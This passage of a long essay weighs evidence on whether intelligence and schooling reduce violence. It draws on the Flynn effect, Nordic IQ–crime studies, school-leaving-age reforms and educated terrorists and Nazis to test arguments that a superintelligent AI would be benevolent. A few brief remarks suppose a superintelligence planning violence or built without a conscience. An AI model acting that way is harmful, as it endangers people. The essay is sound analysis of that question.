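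Shermer's comparison makes the step from puzzles to morals look easier than it is. A person can correctly classify others as human without caring about them. Slave owners knew that the people they owned were human, and wrote laws to punish them for offences that only humans can commit. In *Swords into Syllogisms* (2013), a review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, Randal Hendrickson borrows a related objection from the philosopher Gary Gutting. Someone who believes that people of high rank are entitled to strike people of low rank, and accepts that he could be struck if the ranks were reversed, is consistent but still violent. Hendrickson also recalls Heinrich Himmler's speech to SS officers at Poznań, in which Himmler used argument to help them overcome their natural pity for the Jews they were murdering.

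Reasoning also makes some violence more effective. The Conversation's *The world has never been as safe and peaceful* points out that people who use violence to achieve a goal are reasoning about means and ends. Better reasoning would help them recognize when violence would serve their goals as well as when it wouldn't.

### Do the dates match?

The fall in murder and the rise in test scores match badly in time. In Eisner's averages for Europe, about 96 percent of the fall in homicide had happened by the nineteenth century, before the first widely used intelligence tests and almost all of the gains that psychologists have measured.

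Flynn and his colleague William Dickens suggested that the gains in reasoning may have begun earlier, with the industrial revolution. Even so, they would explain little of the fall in violence, most of which had happened by the eighteenth century, when factories were still rare. Pinker could reply that reason was reducing violence long before anyone tested it, through printing, wider reading and Enlightenment writers' arguments against torture and slavery. This plausibly explains how cruel laws ended, but the evidence for it comes from pamphlets and parliaments, and the twentieth-century test scores add nothing to it.

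The twentieth-century record is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising test scores made people less violent. Scores rose especially fast between the two world wars, and the deadliest war in history followed. Between 1952 and 1985, scores on abstract reasoning rose by 0.43 points a year, about 14 points in all, according to Pietschnig and Voracek. Over much of the same period, homicide increased across Europe and violent crime grew in many rich countries, including the United States. Pinker treats the crime wave of the 1960s and 1970s as a temporary setback with causes of its own. That may be true, but the setback lasted for decades while scores, the supposed cause of peace, were rising quickly.

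More recently, the mismatch has reversed, with test scores and killings both falling in some countries. The most careful work on the decline in scores comes from Norway. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) examined the military test scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and declined for those born later.

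Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers, who have the same parents, and found the same rise, turning point and fall in Norwegian IQ scores among them. Some people had blamed such declines on less intelligent parents having more children. If that were right, scores would fall between families, but brothers born at different times would score about the same, apart from the firstborn's usual small advantage. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, concludes that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, but says the data do not show what it was.

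The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes reversals in Denmark and Finland similar to Norway's. A Danish study, *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, cites research that found falling scores in 13 countries on several continents. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) analysed answers that 394,378 adults in the United States gave between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on figure patterns and on series of letters and numbers, hardly changed on verbal reasoning, and rose on rotating objects in three dimensions.

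Meanwhile the world's homicide rate kept falling, and the American rate has since dropped to its lowest in decades. Supporters of the moral Flynn effect can point out that Norway's later decline was mostly in words and numbers, so the abstract reasoning that Pinker cares about may not have declined. The American result is harder to explain away, because figure patterns are the classic test of abstract reasoning. But the participants were volunteers on a website, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed over the twelve years. Laws and customs that began with better reasoning may also now survive without it.

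This evidence makes it very unlikely that rising test scores were the main cause of the decline in violence. Reasoning could still have a small effect on violence, which other causes could easily hide.

### Pinker's other causes

Pinker's book attributes the decline in violence to five historical forces, of which reason is only one: the state, commerce, the growing influence of women, cosmopolitanism (more contact with distant people and their ideas), and what he calls the escalator of reason. The state and commerce fit the dates of the fall in murder much better than test scores do.

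As kings in Europe brought rival lords under their control, they gave people courts in which to settle disputes and punished those who settled them violently. Trade gave people a reason to keep strangers alive, because strangers could be customers. Both developments were well under way by the seventeenth century, when homicide had already dropped to about a third of its medieval level. Trade also motivated violence, and Hendrickson complains that Pinker says almost nothing about colonial conquest, which was often a commercial enterprise.

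Hendrickson also asks whether American crime fell after the violent 1960s and 1970s more because of prison than because of better manners. The United States imprisoned a far larger share of its population than before, and prisoners can't commit street robberies even if their attitudes toward robbery haven't changed.

The effects of education, the state and commerce are hard to separate, because states need literate officials and merchants need arithmetic. But the state and commerce both work by changing the incentives for violence, so they can restrain a person whose abilities and sympathies have not changed. To the extent that they explain the decline in violence, the decline is evidence about the conditions people lived under more than about their minds.

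### Cooperation between strangers

Historical violence has many causes, so laboratory experiments offer a cleaner test of whether people have changed. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked volunteers to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In another common game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. Because the basic games have stayed much the same, researchers can compare players from different decades.

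Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (2022), collected 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017. They measured cooperation by how often players cooperated or, where players could choose an amount, by the share of their money they contributed. Progressive Charlestown's *Findings offer hope for efforts to address global challenges* (2022) reports that more than 63,000 people took part and that cooperation increased slowly over the period. The news site Silicon Canals puts the increase at 21 percent. Yu Kou, the lead researcher, said the team was surprised, because many people believe that Americans have become less trusting and less committed to the common good.

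A companion study found that cooperation among strangers rose faster in China. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. Silicon Canals gives the increase as 36 percent.

These results are the best evidence for the moral Flynn effect. They concern how people treat strangers, which the effect is supposed to improve, and they measure behaviour with something at stake rather than opinions. But neither study tracked test scores, so they do not show that intelligence was the cause. Yuan and colleagues suggest that rising incomes, the growth of cities, higher education and internet use may explain the Chinese increase, and all of these rose together. Most of the American players were students, and universities admitted a much wider range of people in 2017 than in 1956.

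Cooperation in these games may also have little to do with violence. Among American players, it rose gradually over decades in which violent crime climbed steeply and then fell. Students who share money with a stranger in a laboratory were unlikely to commit violent crimes in the first place.

Shermer says that moral reasoning is what improved, so trends in moral reasoning should provide another direct test. The little evidence available points the other way. PsyPost's *New study finds journalists score far lower in moral reasoning* describes research by Patrick Ferrucci and colleagues, who gave 171 American journalists the Defining Issues Test, a set of ethical dilemmas with questions about which considerations matter most. They scored well below journalists who had taken the test 13 years earlier. Journalism changed a great deal in those years, so the result is weak evidence about everyone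 else, but it is not what one would expect if moral reasoning were generally improving.

### Intelligence and tolerance

Supporters of the moral Flynn effect also point to the attitudes of intelligent people. Shermer's main example is *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), in which Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale compared British children's test scores at age 10 with their views at 30. Children with higher scores grew up to be more opposed to racism, more socially liberal and more in favour of women working, even after the researchers allowed for other influences. The tests came twenty years before the questions about attitudes, so adult opinions cannot have affected the scores.

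In a passage that the economist David Henderson quotes on Econlib, Pinker says his theory predicts that intelligence is linked only with classical liberalism, which puts the freedom and welfare of individuals above tribe, authority and tradition. He also cites research by the economist Bryan Caplan showing that more intelligent Americans are friendlier to immigration and free trade, even after accounting for education, income and politics. Pinker admits that these opinions have no direct connection with violence, but thinks that people who see trade as good for both sides have less reason to rob or expel their neighbours.

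Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford cast doubt on the idea that intelligence reduces prejudice in general. Most earlier studies had asked about groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people. In *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (2016), they used a representative survey of Americans that covered a much wider range of groups. People with lower and higher cognitive ability scores showed about the same amount of prejudice overall, but towards different groups. Those with lower scores were more hostile to groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, and to groups whose members had little choice about belonging. Those with higher scores were more hostile to groups that seemed conservative and conventional and that people join by choice.

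If intelligence mostly changes which outsiders people dislike, a more intelligent population could be just as hostile as before. Disliking people for beliefs they have chosen, as the more intelligent respondents tended to do, seems fairer than disliking them for their skin colour, and it has probably led to fewer lynchings. But wars of religion and political purges were also attacks on people for their beliefs, and some of the persecutors were highly educated.

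A 2025 study by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, raises a different doubt. It used a questionnaire about the basic concerns people draw on when they judge right and wrong. People with higher test scores tended to give less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which can set a group against outsiders and which Pinker would be glad to see weaken. But they also tended to give less weight to care and fairness. They may just be warier of agreeing strongly with broad moral statements. If the answers reflect their feelings, though, the detachment that weakens people's loyalty to their own group may also weaken their compassion.

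## Are more intelligent people less violent?

Historical comparisons are hard to interpret because almost everything about a society changes along with its test scores. Comparing people who grew up in the same country in the same years avoids much of that problem and directly tests Hall's claim about IQ and crime. Pinker (2011), in *Taming the devil within us*, attributed growing peace to rising intelligence, which is more plausible if smarter individuals are also more peaceful. The Nordic countries are the best place to check, because their armies gave most young men intelligence tests and their courts kept thorough records.

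### Conscripts and convictions

The most careful study of violent crime, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), linked the army intelligence test results of 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975 to court records up to 2009. The men took the test at about 18. Their scores fell into nine bands, each about 7.5 IQ points wide, with 5 as the average. The researchers counted convictions for threats, assault, robbery, arson, homicide and similar crimes, but not sexual offences.

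Among men with a full brother, 6.6 percent had at least one violent conviction. The convicted men's average intelligence band was 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the rest, a gap of about 10 IQ points. The paper's conclusion gives the gap as more than a standard deviation, which would be over 15 points, but its averages don't support that. Conviction rates fell as intelligence rose, across the whole scale.

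Frisell and colleagues assume that every man has some inclination to violence, that inclinations follow a bell curve, and that men above a certain threshold are convicted. Their model has a coefficient of −0.19, meaning that each higher band on the test lowers the inclination by 0.19 on the model's scale. In a population where 6.6 percent have a violent conviction, this works out to about 11 percent of men with an IQ of 85, 6 percent at 100, and 2.5 percent at 115.

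Joseph Schwartz and colleagues found much the same in Finland in 2015, using nine measures of offending from official records on 21,513 men born in 1987. The psychologist James Thompson (2015) reproduces their main results in *Dull minds and criminal acts*. Men in the three lowest of nine test-score bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by the age of 21 as men in the three highest. For violent crime, Thompson puts the difference between the bottom and top fifths at roughly tenfold. The pattern was similar for verbal, mathematical and spatial scores.

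The Finnish sample is less complete than the phrase "total birth cohort" in the paper's title suggests. One reader of Thompson's post pointed out that the army gives the test during basic training, so the data leave out men who chose civilian service, got an exemption or dropped out in the first two weeks. These men probably include many of those with the lowest ability.

Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* describes a newer Swedish study, which includes men born as late as 1992. Sofi Oskarsson and colleagues followed nearly 500,000 men who had a parent with a criminal record, some for up to 48 years. Men with the highest scores were convicted at 18 to 40 percent of the rate of men with the lowest, depending on the kind of crime. The pattern was similar among men whose parents had no convictions.

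### How strong is the link?

Some writers conclude from figures like these that intelligence matters more than almost anything else. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, ranks it far above poverty, peers and personality. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*, however, Menard and Morse called the link negligible, and an American Psychological Association task force described a correlation of −0.20 as "very low".

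The sources disagree mainly about how to describe the link between intelligence and violence, whose size is fairly well known. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues at the University of Valencia of 131 studies. Among 33,118 people, the correlations between intelligence and aggressive behaviour ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. The Swedish averages imply a correlation of about −0.18 between a man's test score and whether he had a violent conviction.

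Suppose the correlation is −0.2, at the strong end of that range. Test scores would then account for 4 percent of the variation in violence, which is the square of the correlation. The other 96 percent would come from other things, such as temperament, drink, age, friends and luck, and from errors in measuring violence. The best guess for someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, is that he is 0.2 standard deviations less violent than average. If violence followed a bell curve, he would be less violent than about 58 percent of people. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score would be the less violent about 56 percent of the time.

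A link this weak can still produce a tenfold difference in violent crime. Violent crime is rare, and the people who commit it are at the far end of the range of proneness to violence, where a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people pass the threshold. Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth also leaves out everyone in between. Hall was right that crime rates fall steeply as intelligence rises, but a test score is a very poor guide to whether any one person will be violent. Even among Swedish men with an IQ of 85, nearly nine in ten were never convicted of a violent crime.

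### Comparing brothers

Boys with low scores may be more likely to grow up with parents who neglect them, hit them or break the law, and such a home could lead to both the low score and the violence. Frisell and colleagues tested this by comparing brothers. Brothers who grow up together share their parents, neighbourhood and much of what happens to the family. If a low score were only a sign of a bad home, the brother with the lower score would be no more likely than the other to have a conviction.

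Two earlier studies compared siblings and found no significant link within families, but both were small. One, from 1936, compared 105 delinquents with their siblings, and the other examined 411 thirteen-year-old twins in London. Frisell and colleagues had 119,195 pairs of full brothers and thousands of pairs of half-brothers.

| Pairs of men | Link when compared with men in general | Link between brothers |
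|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |

The link between intelligence and violence is weaker when the brothers being compared have more in common, as one would expect if family caused part of the link. Between full brothers, a little over half of it remains.

Part of that drop comes from measurement error in the tests. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so chance accounts for more of the difference between their scores. Frisell and colleagues calculate that, with a test of normal accuracy, the figure for full brothers would have fallen to between −0.14 and −0.17 even if families had no influence. By that standard, roughly 60 to 70 percent of the link remains. If −0.10 is the real effect, about 8 percent of men with an IQ of 85 would have a violent conviction, compared with about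 4 percent of men with an IQ of 115, a twofold difference rather than the more than fourfold difference in the uncorrected figures.

Oskarsson and colleagues also found that the link between ability and crime was somewhat weaker when they compared brothers, but most of it remained. Comparing brothers can expose a misleading correlation. In the same study, men with a high resting heart rate also had fewer convictions, but mainly because of genes or circumstances that brothers share.

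Brothers still differ in ways that could mislead researchers. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so a gene that affected both reasoning and temper could make one brother less intelligent and more violent than the other. A head injury to one brother could do the same.

### Poverty, school and self-control

Poverty seems to explain little of the link. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the town, the coefficient moved only from −0.19 to −0.18. A Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, also compared siblings and found no causal link between childhood family income and later arrests for violent crime. Sweden and Finland have generous welfare states, though, and poverty may have a greater effect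 on violence elsewhere. Using American data, Mears and Cochran (2013) concluded in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?* that social class and IQ may be too closely related for statistical methods to isolate the effect of IQ.

School failure is another possible explanation. A boy who does badly in class may start to play truant and spend his days with others who do the same. Some studies find that the link weakens once researchers allow for school performance. But children's scores before they start school already go with bad behaviour at that age and with crime in adulthood, as Frisell and colleagues point out, so failure at school cannot be the whole explanation. (Whether extra schooling itself prevents crime is a separate question.)

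Bad behaviour could also lower test scores. A boy who skips lessons learns less, and one who resents the army may not try hard on its test. Some of the Swedish men already had convictions when they took the test. Oskarsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without these men, and the results hardly changed. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a boy can behave badly for years without appearing in court.

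Impulsiveness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Romero-Martínez and colleagues found that low scores are linked mainly to reactive violence, a sudden outburst at a frustration or threat, and less to violence planned to achieve a goal. They suggest that people with weaker reasoning or verbal skills have fewer ways to handle stress and settle quarrels. But impulsiveness might cause both the fights and the low scores. Frisell and colleagues acknowledge that impulsiveness is about as heritable as intelligence, so comparing brothers cannot separate the effects of the two.

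Swedish army psychologists also interviewed conscripts and rated how well they coped with stress and worked with others. In Oskarsson's study, men with the best ratings were convicted at 25 to 44 percent of the rate of men with the worst, nearly as large a difference as the one for intelligence. Men who scored high on the intelligence test also tended to get good ratings. The study analysed scores and ratings separately, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent effect of intelligence is due to temperament.

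If intelligence makes people less violent mostly by helping them control their tempers, this is weak evidence that it would make a machine gentle. A machine without a temper would gain little from such control, and the violence people fear from a superintelligence is planned rather than impulsive.

### Offenders who never get caught

Court records include only offenders who are caught and convicted. Frisell and colleagues think part of their result probably arises because less intelligent offenders are easier to identify, less deceptive, and worse at handling interrogations and trials.

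Differences in getting caught could explain the whole gap in convictions between Swedish men with IQs of 85 and 115 only if the less intelligent offenders were more than four times as likely to be convicted. That is hard to believe when the records cover decades of a man's life. But between brothers the gap is only about twofold, and differences in getting caught could explain a good part of it.

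Homicide offers a rough check on whether intelligent men are simply getting away with violence. Police investigate killings much more thoroughly than fights, so if that explained the difference in scores, the difference should be smaller for killers. Men convicted of homicide had an average band of 3.6, and men convicted of assault had an average of 3.8. There were few enough killers that the two averages may not really differ, but there is no sign that the difference is smaller for killers.

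Researchers can also measure crime without court records, by asking people what they have done. Frisell and colleagues cite earlier research that found the link in self-reported crime as well. James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, found the opposite in a survey described in *Criminal Genius* (2016). He asked 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 people with an average of 115.4 about 72 offences, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide. More of the high-IQ group admitted to offences, and they reported committing them more often.

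*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) looked at the violent offences separately. The high-IQ group reported more offences and more arrests, but fewer convictions. One would expect this if intelligent offenders were better at escaping punishment. An anonymous reader of James Thompson's post, who claimed a high IQ and a high social position, reported being caught committing crimes a few times but avoiding conviction through fast talking, an expensive lawyer and a deal with a victim. Money helped as much as intelligence in that account, and the two often go together.

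The survey is weak evidence that very intelligent people are more violent. Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from a society for people with exceptional scores, from elite universities, and from British and American prisons. The comparison group consisted of distance-learning students, with no prisoners added. These students answered seven years later. They were also well above average in intelligence, so the survey doesn't compare highly intelligent people with the general population. Oleson had to estimate some of the IQs from education or occupation. The survey also counted attempted suicide and carrying a concealed weapon as violent offences.

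### The top of the scale

Hall's argument depends on the link continuing among the most intelligent people, as it did in Sweden. In Finland, the pattern was close to a straight line, but men in the second-lowest group offended slightly more than those in the lowest, and offending rose slightly among the highest scorers. Thompson suggests that the lowest-scoring men may have carers who supervise them.

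Mears and Cochran found a more pronounced curve in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey. They used statistical matching to compare people with similar backgrounds but different IQ scores, and found less offending at both low and high IQs than in the middle. Offending therefore didn't fall steadily as IQ rose, although highly intelligent people still offended less than those in the middle. Their doubts about separating IQ from social class apply to this curve too, so the Nordic results are probably the better guide to violence.

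Intelligence may restrain people who have ordinary feelings for others but make people with little conscience more dangerous. Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* describes a study that followed young offenders for seven years. Psychopathy is a pattern of personality that includes callousness and a lack of remorse. Among the offenders who scored high on it, those with higher IQs went on to commit the widest variety of aggressive offences. The researchers did not find the same interaction between IQ and psychopathy for crimes committed for money. Because the study included only offenders, the result may not apply to psychopathic people who never appear in court. It is still troubling in light of Hall's fear that somebody would build an AI without a conscience.

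### Presidents and battle deaths

In *Better Angels*, Pinker extended the link from crime to war. He used estimates of the IQs of 42 American presidents that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had published in 2006. Simonton based them on biographical information, personality ratings and older estimates, and filled the gaps with statistical methods. Pinker compared the estimates for presidents since the Second World War with the battle deaths in wars that involved the United States while they were in office. Each extra point of presidential IQ was associated with 13,440 fewer deaths. Pinker added that it was more accurate to say that the three smartest postwar presidents, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton, had kept the country out of destructive wars.

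Only eleven presidents held office between the end of the Second World War and 2008. With eleven cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.6 before researchers would normally rule out chance. They would need about 200 cases to be likely to detect a correlation of −0.2. The IQ estimates could easily be wrong by several points, and biographers may describe a president as less intelligent because they know his presidency ended in a disastrous war.

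Most of the deaths occurred in the Korean and Vietnam wars, so the result depends largely on who was president at the time. Truman was president when North Korea invaded the South, and his intelligence had little to do with that decision. Kennedy greatly increased the number of American military advisers in Vietnam, but the war reached its full size after his death, under Johnson, who kept many of the people who had advised Kennedy. Kennedy came close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. If that crisis had ended in war, the same calculation would have made intelligent presidents look by far the most dangerous.

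## Does schooling reduce violence?

Governments have often changed the age at which children may leave school. Researchers have used these changes as natural experiments to test whether education prevents crime or is merely more common among people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. They cannot run a similar test for intelligence, because they cannot randomly make some children more intelligent and then count the crimes they commit as adults.

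### What a new leaving age can show

In the American censuses of 1960 to 1980, about 0.8 percent of white men and 3.6 percent of black men who had not finished high school were in prison or jail. Men with more schooling were less likely to be incarcerated, but schooling may not be the reason. A boy who cares little about the future has less reason both to study and to fear prison, so he might drop out and steal even if schooling has no effect on crime. An arrest at 16 can also end a boy's education.

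Suppose one state raises its school-leaving age from 16 to 17 and its neighbour does not. Boys born a year or two apart should have similar temperaments and families, but the new law keeps some of them in school longer. If crime then falls among the boys covered by the law and not among boys in the neighbouring state, temperament is unlikely to be the reason. Most pupils would have stayed on anyway, so researchers divide the change in crime by the change in schooling to estimate the effect on those the law kept in school.

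England and Wales raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16 in September 1972. In *The Crime Reducing Effect of Education*, Machin, Marie and Vujić (2010) compared men who left school before and after the change. The share with no qualifications fell by 5.7 percentage points and the conviction rate fell by 4.7 percent. That is a reduction in convictions of about 0.82 percent for each percentage-point fall in the share without qualifications.

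Lochner and Moretti had pioneered the method in *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2002), using changes in American state schooling laws between 1914 and 1974. They found that an extra year of school lowered a man's chance of being incarcerated on census day by about 0.1 percentage points if he was white and 0.4 if he was black. Each reduction is roughly a tenth of the incarceration rate among men of the same race who had not finished high school. Schooling had not already been rising before the laws changed, and states that tightened their laws did not hire more police at the same time. Simply comparing men of similar age and origin with more and less schooling gave almost the same estimates, so the simple comparison was not far wrong in this case.

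Sweden extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and its municipalities made the change at different times during the 1950s and 1960s. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015) found that each extra year of schooling made men 6.7 percent less likely to have a conviction and 15.5 percent less likely to go to prison. It found no clear effect on women, although an earlier version with a smaller sample had found one. The reform also stopped schools from separating abler pupils at an early age, so the extra years may not explain the whole effect.

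The largest set of recent reforms comes from the United States. In *Why Does Education Reduce Crime?*, Bell, Costa and Machin (2018) studied 30 changes to state laws since 1980, 29 of which made pupils stay in school longer. Arrests of men aged 15 to 24 fell by about 6 percent after those 29 changes. The other change, in Texas in 1985, in effect lowered the school-leaving age, and arrests there rose by about 9 percent.

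All these estimates are for pupils who would otherwise have left school as early as they could. They do not measure the effect of another year of education on people who already have a lot of it.

### Theft and violence

The argument about benevolence depends on the evidence about violence, which is less consistent than the evidence on theft. A second Swedish study, *Education and criminal behavior* (2015), examined a reform that made some upper-secondary courses longer and more general. The table includes this study with the four others.

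| Study | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Lochner and Moretti, arrests per extra year of average schooling | burglary and larceny down about 6%, car theft 20% | murder and assault down almost 30%, robbery unchanged, rape up |
| Machin and colleagues, convictions per point fewer men without qualifications | down 0.85 to 1% | no clear effect |
| Hjalmarsson and colleagues, 2011 version, men's convictions per extra year | down 10% | down 13% |
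| *Education and criminal behavior*, longer upper-secondary courses | down | no significant fall |
| Bell and colleagues, arrests per reform | down about 5% | down about 5% |

The English estimate for violence is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the Swedish one. Lochner and Moretti could not explain why arrests for rape rose. In Brazil, where violence is far more common, *Do Compulsory Schooling Laws Always Work?* (2020) found only small effects on homicide among 15- to 19-year-olds after some municipalities made high school compulsory. Schooling probably reduces violent crime modestly in rich countries.

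Schooling also moves some violence into schools. *Crime and Education* (Machin and Sandi, 2024) describes a study of 29 American jurisdictions that compared school days with teacher-training days, when pupils stay at home. Property crime was lower on school days, but violence was higher, probably because school brings so many teenagers together. *Youth crime and delinquency in and out of school* (Boshoff, Machin and Sandi) found that pupils in England commit more thefts and more serious violence when schools are closed, but less minor violence. After Queensland, Australia, made teenagers stay in education, training or work until 17, its schools disciplined more of them for violence, according to the Economics Observatory. Police records miss much of the violence at school, so they may overstate the fall in violence.

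### Why crime falls

Schooling could reduce crime in several ways. It takes up time that teenagers might otherwise spend committing crimes. It raises their later wages, so they would lose more income by going to prison. It may teach them patience, so that they give more weight to future punishment. It may also change their values so that they no longer want to hurt or rob anyone, which is the only one of these effects that would resemble benevolence.

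Higher wages can explain most of the older American results. Lochner and Moretti combined the extra pay high-school graduates earn with other economists' estimates of how much arrests fall as wages rise. They calculated that wages alone would produce an effect about as large as the one they found. Higher wages can reduce violence as well as theft, because violent crimes bring long sentences and a well-paid man loses more income in prison.

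Wages cannot explain the newer results, because the reforms that Bell and colleagues studied had almost no effect on pay. The reforms also reduced the share of men who never finished high school by only about half a percentage point. Yet arrests also fell among men aged 19 to 24, who had already left school. Bell and colleagues call this lasting effect dynamic incapacitation. A boy who is in school during the years when he is most likely to offend may leave without a criminal record, criminal friends or any practice at crime, and then find it easier to stay out of trouble.

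Data that follow individuals in Queensland support this explanation. The reform cut the chance of an alleged offence between ages 18 and 23 by 24 percent among young men with no alleged offence between 15 and 17, but by only about 7 percent among those who had already been in trouble. If lessons had improved everyone's character, one would expect a larger reduction than this in the second group.

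The effect on violence also faded quickly in the American data. Arrests for violent crime were about 9 percent lower at 19 and 20, but only 1 percent lower at 23 and almost unchanged at 24. The effect of a lasting change in values should not wear off within five years of leaving school. In Sweden, however, the effect on convictions of all kinds continued into men's forties, so the American pattern may not be typical.

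Fraud offers another test of whether schooling makes people more honest, since greater honesty should reduce fraud as well as theft. *The long-run and heterogeneous impact of educational policy on crime* (2025) used Chinese court verdicts and found that compulsory schooling reduced theft but had no significant effect on fraud. Cano-Urbina and Lochner's *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime* (2019) found that schooling reduced American women's arrests for violence and theft but not for white-collar crime, and linked the effect mostly to women's marriage prospects. Education also helps people get office jobs in which they can embezzle, and this could hide some improvement in honesty. Still, the pattern fits better with schooling changing which crimes are worth committing than with it making people more honest.

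Some evidence suggests that schooling reduces crime by changing character. Machin and Sandi describe research by the economist James Heckman and colleagues on young American men with the weakest skills. Moving these men from the bottom to the top tenth in non-cognitive skills, which include traits such as self-control, would greatly reduce their risk of prison, while the same improvement in cognitive skills would reduce it only slightly. In Boston, children who attended public preschool were less likely to be locked up as juveniles, though their scores on state tests were no higher. Hjalmarsson and colleagues cite a study by Costas Meghir and colleagues of a Swedish reform that lengthened schooling. The sons of men who went through the longer schooling were 2.5 percent less likely to have a conviction. The reform didn't keep the sons themselves in class for longer, so better parenting is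 a plausible reason, though richer fathers are another.

None of these studies measured whether schooling made people care more about others. The evidence for character also fits Hall's argument poorly, because it concerns habits that children learn from adults and has little to do with how well they reason.

### Schools and civil war

Education might also make civil war less likely. Thyne (2006), in *ABC's, 123's, and the Golden Rule*, proposed two reasons. A government that pays for schools shows people that it is trying to improve their lives, which reduces their grievances. School also gives people ways to settle disputes peacefully and makes them less willing to risk joining a rebellion. Thyne compared enrolment, literacy and education spending with the outbreak of civil wars from 1980 to 1999, and found support for both ideas.

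The link could also arise because violence reduces schooling. Lai and Thyne (2007), in *The Effect of Civil War on Education, 1980–97*, describe how fighting can destroy school buildings, drive away or kill teachers, and divert money to the army. Countries with good schools also tend to have working courts, and the courts could be preventing rebellion rather than the schools.

How a country distributes schooling may matter as much as how much it has. *Polarized Education Levels and Civil War* (2016) covers 146 countries from 1950 to 2014 and finds civil war more likely where the population is split between highly educated and uneducated people. The paper suggests this is because the two groups come to hold very different political beliefs. If so, educating only part of a population could make civil war more likely.

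Governments may also have wanted schools to make people more peaceful from the start. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination*, examined primary enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. After a civil war, enrolment rose by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from a starting point of 20 percent. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Members of the elite argued that schooling would improve the morals of the masses and so prevent another revolt.

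If such schools worked, they made people more obedient to the state. That helps prevent rebellion, but it offers no protection when the state itself sets out to kill people.

### Educated killers

Terrorists are often better educated than the people around them. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 fighters from the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah who had died in action. About 47 percent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 percent of Lebanese of similar age. In a poll of Palestinians in December 2001, support for armed attacks on Israelis was no lower among the better educated.

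These figures do not show that schooling turns people into terrorists, because terrorist groups can select educated recruits. A small secret group can choose among its volunteers, and it will prefer those who can follow a plan and cross a border without attracting attention. Rebel armies have to be less selective because a civil war needs thousands of fighters. This may be why education can be associated with fewer civil wars even though educated people are common among terrorists. Educated people also tend to take more interest in politics, including its violent forms.

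In *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog report that about 44 percent of the university-educated violent Islamists whose subject they could trace had studied engineering. That was three to four times the share expected from the student population. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a degree in mechanical engineering from an American university.

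Gambetta and Hertog thought that groups recruiting engineers to build bombs explained little. They favored a combination of two causes: many engineers in the Islamic world had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then found no suitable job, and engineering may attract people who like clear answers and strict order. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work more easily, they were not unusually common among the militants. Terrorism is so rare that even a fourfold risk leaves nearly all engineers peaceful, but training in rigorous reasoning did not prevent the few who became militants from joining.

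In Nazi Germany, educated men organised murder on a far larger scale. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight had doctorates, mostly in law. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union, shot more than a million people with the help of police and local collaborators. Three of the units' four original commanders had doctorates, and one of the three, Otto Rasch, had two doctorates.

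Selection again explains part of this. Senior German officials usually had law degrees, and the SS recruited ambitious young graduates to run its security service, so almost any meeting of such men would have included several with doctorates. The figures show that education did not stop these men from killing, but not that it made them more willing to kill. These men were also far more educated than the boys who benefited from the leaving-age reforms, who were at the bottom of the educational scale.

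### Aaronson's scientists

In his 2023 essay, Aaronson grants that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says most of these were second-rate people who resented better colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. If he is right, moderate intelligence may leave people open to an evil cause while the highest intelligence protects them.

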